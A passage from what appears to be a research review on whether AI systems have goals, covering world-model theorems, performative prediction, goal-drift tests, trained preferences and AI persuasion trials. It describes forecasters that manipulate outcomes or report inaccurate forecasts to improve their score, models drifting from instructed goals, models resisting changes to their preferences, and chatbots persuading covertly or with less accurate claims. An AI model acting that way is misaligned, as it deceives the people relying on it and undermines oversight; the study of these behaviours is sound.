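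Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change their environment. Their agents receive goals made up of several steps, and the method is to offer either-or goals and see which half the agent goes for. Suppose the household's ordering system can choose between placing ten orders of which at most k arrive on time and placing ten of which more than k do. If it goes for "more than k" when k is 6 but for "at most k" when k is 7, it is behaving as if each order has a 65% to 74% chance of arriving on time. Goals with more steps narrow the range:

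|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, P̂ is the estimate of P from the agent's choices, and n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals. The agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Suppose P is ½ and δ is ½, so the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best. If it does this for goals of up to 101 steps, P̂ must be within 0.1 of P. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, P̂ must be within 0.01.

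An agent that only has to get the next step right doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent, which always chooses optimally but whose choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. They also warn that their main theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem assumes the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from Dovetail Research, removes both assumptions, although a randomising agent's choices reveal a less accurate model.

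### Why the converse fails

None of this shows that a system with a good world model is an agent. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to work out good decisions, but only once someone has supplied a measure of what counts as good. A household can use a predictor to decide how many rolls of toilet paper to order so that it doesn't run out, and someone who wants the household to run out can use the same predictor and order none. The predictions are equally accurate for both, so they can't contain a preference for either outcome.

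To become part of an agent, a predictor needs a goal and a way to search through actions and carry one out, but a short program can supply both. The theorems therefore support the idea that knowledge and goals are separate, but they don't show that the two are hard to combine.

### Training for action

If predicting and acting are separate abilities, training a model to act might make it worse at predicting. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. The models trained with RLHF were worse than the originals at predicting Wikipedia, scientific papers and news stories.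 They were also worse at predicting chatbot conversations, even though they had learned to produce this kind of text. Further training on the training sets that accompanied the test texts didn't eliminate the difference.

Li and colleagues think the RLHF models produce a narrower range of text because they plan ahead. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models. In a sample of 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the RLHF models' answers to the same prompt tended to repeat the same phrases in the same order. On average, a quarter of the answers to a prompt shared a passage about a sentence long. These repeated phrases act like the headings of an outline. Li and colleagues argue that some trade-off between acting and predicting is unavoidable in a model of a given size, because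 an agent has to make its own future predictable, while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in what other people might write. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* cites the result as a sign that reinforcement learning pushes models towards acting as coherent agents.

But this trade-off concerns predicting what strangers will write. A model that has learned to write one careful kind of answer will give a low probability to a rambling forum post, yet it could still have become better at predicting what a supplier's server does with an order. Li and colleagues also tested only a few models, all now old.

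Later work on agents looks at the second kind of prediction. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains a single model to act and to predict what it will observe next, using the same task runs for both, which suggests that the two abilities can improve together. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict its environment raised the accuracy of the predictions in its written reasoning from 69.9% to 78.3% on a set of command-line tasks. The training also helped it act. In one task, the model was about to change a setting on a mail server, but it predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before checking that setting, so it changed a different one.

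Comparing a model before and after such training can't show that better predictions caused better actions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) added the controls needed to test this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained a small language model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and rewarded it for predicting what it would observe next. They rewarded a second copy for matching an observation from some other moment, which was usually not what came next, and a third copy by coin flip.

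| Reward for | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| The true next observation | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| A mismatched observation | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| A coin flip | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The copy trained on mismatched observations became much worse at predicting, but it acted almost as well as the copy trained on true ones. When Che and colleagues removed the list of permitted actions, the mismatched copy did better than the other, succeeding 15% of the time against 9%. All the trained copies compared more options before acting and got stuck less often, repeating themselves in 2% to 3% of their steps, compared with 25% for the untrained model. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from breaking bad habits, and even random rewards were enough to do that. A stronger model with fewer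 such habits might gain more from accurate predictions.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem about general agents. The theorem assumes an agent that succeeds consistently at many long goals, whereas this agent succeeds in a third of its attempts at short tasks. The theorem also concerns what someone could infer from an agent's choices, and a model that has learned to write down wrong predictions may still make the choices that correct predictions would lead to.

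### When a forecast changes the outcome

The experiments so far treat a prediction as having no effect on the world. But some predictions are performative, meaning that announcing them changes the probability of what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and then the patient dies. Other forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange extra care that prevents the readmission.

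As a result, some questions have more than one accurate answer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simpler version, if the AI announces a risk below 0.2, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.02. If it announces 0.2 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. An announcement of 0.5 would therefore be wrong, but an announcement of either 0.02 or 0.99 would be accurate.

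Suppose the newspaper scores the AI by squared error, the square of the gap between the announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. For an accurate forecast q, the expected squared error is:

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

This comes to 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the low forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the high one. An AI that picks the answer with the better expected score will announce 0.99 and cause the run, only because a collapse that is 99% certain is easier to predict than a survival that is 98% certain. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, also favors the high forecast, with an expected loss of about 0.056 compared with 0.098 for the low one.

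### Accuracy and selection by score

An AI can want to be accurate without preferring the run. Suppose another AI only corrects its mistakes. Each month it announces a risk of failure for one of many similar banks, sees how often such banks fail after that announcement, and announces that frequency next time. If it starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.02 and stays there, because 2% of banks fail after it announces 0.02. Announcing 0.99 would have scored better, but the AI never compares the two.

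If this AI starts at 0.5, it moves to 0.99 and stays there, and banks collapse. Its forecasts cause the runs, but it didn't choose the forecasts for that effect. If an AI instead announces 0.99 because the resulting run will improve its score, the announcement is an action. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several ways of training a predictor work like the correcting AI. These methods hold the probability of the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, so the predictor settles on an accurate answer based on things like its starting point, not on which answer scores best.

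Selecting an AI by its score can even make it inaccurate on purpose. Suppose depositors respond more gradually, so that an announced risk of p leads to failure with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. But if the AI announces 1, the bank fails with probability 0.8, and the expected squared error is 0.20. An AI that wanted the best score would declare failure certain while expecting the bank to survive one time in five. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts influence results, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, under fairly mild assumptions.

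*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways such selection could arise without anyone building it deliberately. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. A model trained only on past events might keep aiming to score well in a setting where it can influence events. Developers or markets might also select between forecasters. For example, if a company runs one forecaster that has settled at 0.02 and another that has settled at 0.99, and keeps whichever had the lower error last year, it will usually keep the one that causes runs, even though neither forecaster compared possible forecasts. LawZero's rule of consequence invariance forbids developers to choose between predictors this way, but it can't stop customers from doing so.

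### Proposed remedies

Changing the scoring formula helps only to a limited extent. For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found formulas that keep the best-scoring forecast within any chosen margin of accuracy. But these formulas penalize the same size of error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a predictor trained with one might learn very little where the penalties are small. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no formula can keep the best-scoring forecast close to accurate in general. Even a formula that ensured accuracy could leave the predictor preferring one accurate answer to another.

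Another proposal is to ask about a world that the forecast can't influence, for example by asking how likely the bank is to fail if nobody reads the answer. Frightening depositors then wouldn't make the forecast more accurate. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer describes the wrong world as soon as somebody reads it. Suppose the bank would fail with probability 0.25 if the newspaper printed nothing, but with probability 0.99 if it printed that truthful answer. Testing the answers is also awkward, because the newspaper can check them only when it keeps them secret.

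One could instead ask what would happen after each decision a reader might make, but this gives the predictor a new way to raise its score by predicting falsely. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The decision-maker takes whichever action looks better from the predictions, and the predictor receives a logarithmic score for that action only. If the predictor reports both probabilities accurately, its expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it reports only 0.2 for the better action, the decision-maker takes the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to about −0.56.

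Hudson proposes asking two predictors and rewarding each with the difference between its score and the other's. Neither then gains by steering the decision towards a more predictable action, because both scores rise together. Lying also becomes risky. Suppose both predictors falsely give the better action a probability of 0.2, and one of them switches to the truth. If the decision-maker goes by the more favourable forecast, as in one of Hudson's schemes, the honest predictor will beat the liar by about 0.22 on average. Hudson proves that the decision-maker then chooses the best action, and that no symmetric scoring rule without this kind of competition can guarantee it.

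The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. In the basic scheme, they have no firm reason to be honest about actions that nobody takes. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictors can still influence which dish the professor orders.

Heitzig would leave the influence alone and take away the choice between accurate answers. The predictor reports a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies:

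C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Here f(C′) is the probability of the event if people read the answer C′. A reader might take only part of an answer seriously, so the formula requires every part of it to lead to a probability that the answer includes. Each probability in the answer must also result from some part of it. Many sets of probabilities may meet these conditions, and the predictor must report the smallest. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists, so the predictor has no choice about which to report. If the forecast doesn't affect the event, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

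In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If she is told 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that figure becomes her actual chance. Without a forecast, her chance is 0.4. The smallest set contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because if she starts at 0.4 and keeps asking for an updated forecast, the figure drifts down to 0.1. A second version of the rule has to include every self-fulfilling figure, so it returns the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. This is fairer to the optimistic outcomes but gives her little information. The designers have to decide in advance which version to use.

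The rule doesn't prevent harm. Suppose again that the bank would fail with probability 0.25 if the newspaper printed nothing, and that answers have to be intervals. The set must include 0.25, the result of silence, and 0.99, the result of announcing 0.25. The newspaper prints "between 0.25 and 0.99", and depositors, who panic at anything from 0.2 upwards, start a run. The bank fails even though the predictor didn't choose that outcome. The method also depends on estimates of how people would react to many answers they will never see. Only the estimate for the printed answer gets tested, and Heitzig lists this among the open questions.

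### An experiment to tell two predictors apart

Watching a bank fail after a forecast of 0.99 doesn't reveal what kind of predictor made it, because the correcting AI can end up there too. Gradual responses give a cleaner test, since only one forecast is accurate in each case. Researchers could let a predictor learn how depositors respond, score it by squared error, and change the response:

| Probability that the bank fails after a forecast of p | Predictor that ignores its influence | Predictor that uses its influence |
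|---|---|---|
| 0.6, because nobody sees the forecast | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 | 0 |

A predictor that only corrects its errors settles on the accurate forecast each time. One that uses its influence switches its forecast from 1 to 0 after a modest change in how depositors respond, and it stops exaggerating when nobody sees its forecasts. The hidden forecasts are an important control, because a predictor that also announced 1 there would just be overconfident. The causal definition of an agent suggests the same kind of test, in which we change what a system's outputs do and see whether the outputs change.

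Training can produce steering if it rewards steering, as in a related experiment that Hudson ran in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. In one condition, training adjusted the predictors partly according to how their forecasts swayed the decision-maker. They became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When Hudson removed this influence from the training signal, the manipulation declined. Competition between two differing forecasts from the same model reduced it faster and further.

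Researchers could learn more by training a predictor only on events that its forecasts couldn't affect, and then testing it with the depositors in the second row. If it announced 1, it would have learned to use its influence without being rewarded for doing so. A forecast of 0.6 would be harder to interpret, because the predictor might not have learned that depositors read its forecasts. The researchers could check by asking it how likely the bank would be to fail after announcements of 0, 0.6 and 1. A predictor that correctly answers 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, but still announces 0.6, can predict its influence and isn't using it to improve its score.

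## Whether tests find goals in language models

The experiment with the depositors would test a predictor for one goal, a better score. Researchers have tested language models for goals more broadly. They have good evidence that a model can pursue a goal written into its prompt. The evidence is mixed on whether training gives models preferences, so that they rank outcomes without being told how. There is little evidence that a model keeps a goal across different contexts when nobody has set it.

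### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

Dennett thought that a system has goals if assuming so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes nothing gives each direction a probability of ½. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, can give the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. The measure is how much this assumption raises the average log-probability of the mouse's moves:

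(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse scores 0 if it moves at random or if its moves don't affect whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable.

Success at an easy goal is weak evidence that a system has that goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the goal-directedness score fell, because more ways of moving would have reached the target anyway. Similarly, a household that never runs out of toilet paper hasn't learned much about its ordering system if almost any ordering rule would have kept the cupboard stocked.

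MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simple programs that move around grids, not on language models. They warn that applying it to the text a language model writes would reveal little, because any program that always gives the same output for the same input gets the top score for the "goal" of producing exactly that output. The goal has to concern a later effect of the output, such as the number of rolls in the cupboard. Even a strongly goal-directed system can get a low score if researchers don't think of the right variable to test.

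### Using abilities for a given goal

A system can also fail at a goal because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate skill from goal-directedness by comparing a model with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

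In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly off. To find out how large the model's errors were, the researchers separately asked it for the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's actual ones 16.5 cm. The model's towers are 1.5 cm taller than random ones, and the simulated towers are 2 cm taller, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the best towers its measurements allow.

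Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1, the score for a model that fully uses its abilities. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

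These models pursued the goal in the prompt, but without using their full ability, possibly because training had also taught them to keep answers short and finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such aims could compete with careful measuring, and that they tested only for the goal in the prompt. Their method also assumes that a model does its best on the single block. If it doesn't, its score will be too high. The tested models are now well behind the best, but the same test would work on newer ones.

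An agent can also keep acting without pursuing its goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested models in simulated households, science laboratories and an online shop, replacing the description of the task with "xxxx" but leaving the record of earlier steps in place. The models often kept acting, and some did so after writing that the task was missing. This can be sensible, since the earlier steps sometimes make the next one obvious. But as with the rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, activity alone is not reliable evidence of a goal.

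### A map and a plan inside the model

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that tests of behaviour have problems when goals are vague or the agent is uncertain about its situation. An agent that walks into a wall may have no goal, or it may be wrong about where the wall is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these two explanations by looking inside a model.

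Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids written out as text, and compared each move with the best available move. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one direction.

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. Under the causal definition of an agent, this kind of change is evidence of agency, because the key no longer helped. But 75% of the model's wrong moves in the grids without a door were still towards the key. In another grid with two equally short paths, the model picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect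 that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt.

The researchers then trained a small network to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason. The network got about 70% of squares right and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58% would have been correct on this decoded map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, although some would match the map by chance because there are only four possible moves. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves fitted the real grid and 82.5% fitted the decoded map, so the map probably misses something that the model uses.

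Another network predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time from the model's activity after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were harder to predict. From the activity before reasoning, the network got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Researchers can decode information that a model doesn't use, so Arghal and colleagues changed the model's activity to see whether its moves changed. Changing a single layer at the points where they had decoded the map had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The model's activity contains information about the goal and the upcoming moves, but the experiment doesn't show that the decoded map guides those moves.

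### Keeping a goal under pressure

A stronger test of a prompted goal is whether a model keeps to it when other text encourages a different one. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this over more than 100,000 tokens and found that every model drifted from its goal to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages urged it to cut emissions instead. Drift was scored on a scale from 0, with all the money in stocks that served the goal, to 1, with all of it in stocks that went against the goal.

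Over 30 steps, drift stayed at about zero for every model except the older GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a fund that GPT-4o-mini had been running, along with the record of that model's drift. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, continued to drift. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests.

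In another experiment, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. The models that kept maximising profit may have retained the goal after the instruction changed, or they may just have continued the pattern, since the record still contained 15 steps of trading for profit.

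Deleting the prompt and any stored text would show whether a model's goal came from that text or from training. The result is easy to predict, though, because a goal that came only from the text disappears with it. A goal that persists across conversations without stored text has to come from training.

### Preferences without a goal in the prompt

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such products of training by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average value μ and a variance σ²:

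P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better one set of values predicts all the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

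Developers are unlikely to have wanted some of the values. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Larger models were also less favourable to future changes in their own preferences, although Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the models would resist such changes.

A model may favour whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always says "A" therefore counts as indifferent. The wording of the question matters less than the task the model is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made the choices either as a standalone task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. When Llama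 3.3 70B compared countries, rewording the question made a significant difference in 10% of tests, and changing the writing task did so in 37%.

The broad ranking of outcomes stayed similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. For example, saving a life ranked above being in debt in every context. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another. When the context was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It didn't do so for any region when the context was a news article or a Reddit post, or when no context was given.

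This counts against treating an exchange rate as a fixed fact about a model, but not against trained preferences altogether, since the broad ranking was stable. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a model writing a Reddit post has different preferences or is choosing what it expects the user to want.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that one model can contain several coherent rankings. If a model follows the ranking A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A a third and C > A > B a third, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three each, although no single ranking contains a cycle. They found more inconsistency in seven models than random noise around one ranking could explain, even with the wording and order fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a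 single ranking did.

The same inconsistency appeared when the models judged which of two cities had more people, so several rankings needn't mean several sets of values. Describing the answers of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, took the equivalent of nearly five rankings for city populations but only about two and a half for moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B's answers to the dilemmas took just one.

### Whether preferences affect what models do

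A model can choose "A" without giving anything up, so a better test is whether a preference changes its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first confirmed that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, had coherent preferences. A ranking fitted to some of their choices predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

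| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| Prize that funds a harmful cause, against no prize | 40.5% |

The models' own rankings made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. An instruction to try harder improved the work, so the models had not already been doing their best. They also did not ignore the prize, because harmful causes made their work worse even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The drop in quality is therefore better evidence of a trained preference than the rankings are, since it appeared in work where nobody asked the models what they preferred.

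*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' answers and their actions in strategic games. When researchers asked directly, the models' answers implied more concern for the other player's payoff and the environment than their moves did. People's actions don't always match their answers either, but the gap means that researchers can't determine a model's goals just by asking it.

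### What models do without a task

The most direct test for goals that nobody has set is to give a model tools and no task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders of records from imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The records contained unfinished business, including overdue decisions and figures that didn't match. The prompts were no more specific than "Do what you want." or "You have no assigned task."

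The models read the records in 97% of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. In 80% they reached the limit on turns or time without writing a file, and in about a third they wrote that they needed an instruction. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, the models produced something in 86% of runs.

A model's level of activity seems fairly stable. Models that produced more here also tended to produce more in an empty folder (correlation 0.79). But a habit of writing files isn't a goal. Apertus 8B produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, and most of it was filler.

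Most of these models are small or old, and one result suggests that stronger ones behave differently. When given the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on some of the unfinished tasks in 87% of its runs, compared with 3% for the other nine models. The prompt set only a vague goal, and the model had to work out what would meet it.

The scaffold also affects what agents do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes one that kept agents running by feeding their output back to them. The agents built projects, investigated how they themselves worked or wrote philosophy, and different model families had different tendencies. A theme that recurs across runs is closer to a goal that nobody set. To show that it is one, researchers would have to obstruct the agent or move it to a different setting, and see whether it returned to the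 theme.

### Which results each view of goals would accept

For Dennett and Soares, the trading experiment is good evidence of a goal, because the best models kept working towards profit while messages pushed them away from it. The goal belongs to the model together with its instructions, though. Under the causal definition, the test with the key carries more weight, because the model mostly ignored the key once there was no door, so its behaviour changed with the usefulness of the action. The "xxxx" experiment is important for Dung's distinction between habits and goals, because it suggests that some of what agents do is habit.

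Butlin would need to know how the model was trained before accepting any of these results, because a model and an exact imitation of it would get the same scores. LawZero's researchers would accept the forced choices, at least as a warning about what training can produce. Someone who sees a model as a simulator of characters would reply that the choices belong to the character. That view fits the shifts between a school essay and a Reddit post well, but it needs something more to explain why the broad ranking stays stable. One possible explanation is that nearly every character in the training text would rather save a life than owe money.

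People who think goals require a living body would accept none of this evidence. These tests measure which outcomes a model chooses or brings about, not whether it has to keep itself in existence, so no score could persuade Jaeger that the outcomes matter to the model. The idle runs don't support his view either, because he would have said the models wanted nothing even if they had worked through every overdue decision in the folder.

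## What systems running on servers have changed in the world

A model can change something outside its server without having goals of its own, but it needs a reader, program or machine to act on what it writes. The recorded cases differ in who or what acted on the output, whether the system chose that output for its effect, and how much people had arranged beforehand.

### Persuading readers

Researchers have measured these systems' effects on readers more carefully than their other effects, because they can compare people who talk with a persuasive chatbot with people who don't. In the largest set of trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which was told to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement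 from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked with a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 ended up almost 12 points closer to its side than a control group. In a follow-up to an earlier trial with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. But the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

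In most of these conversations, it's hard to tell whether the model chose its words for their effect or imitated people who argue. There is less doubt in one version of the experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Sending a message chosen this way is an action, although the researchers set the aim. The method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, but added less than 1 point on average for the leading commercial models.

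In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against people with a talent for persuasion. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved readers, in points | The AI's lead, in points |
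|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People who think an AI's outputs limit its effects would expect this result.

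The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. Few donors would say that giving to a children's charity was against theirs. Still, anyone who accepts the prediction now has to explain why an AI that beats experts at ordinary persuasion wouldn't also beat them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

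*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with campaign advertising in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that a state's residents pay. Talking with a chatbot raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The difference may partly reflect how long people paid attention to each, since the video lasted a minute at most and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words.

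In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign a real petition after a conversation with an AI. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

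The versions of the AI that changed the most minds differed from those that gained the most signatures. Supplying facts was the best way to change views but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while views changed mainly among people who didn't. This fits the argument that a system can get things done by finding people who are already willing. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers had paid everyone to take part.

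### Persuasion in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people talk with a chatbot about whatever they like. They built a chatbot service, and voters in three American states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

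The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

After five weeks, only a third of the people with the hidden version had seen a mention of the subject. The researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service to make a mention more likely, but 40% still never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

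But the lack of openings can't be the whole explanation. If the entire effect came from the 60% who saw the subject mentioned, their views moved by 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so passing remarks also seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does. In another part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The participants' views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the shift remained three weeks later.

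A company could make its chatbot raise a subject more often, but users might notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues point out that a company risks losing users if its chatbot does this.

### A protest and two crowds

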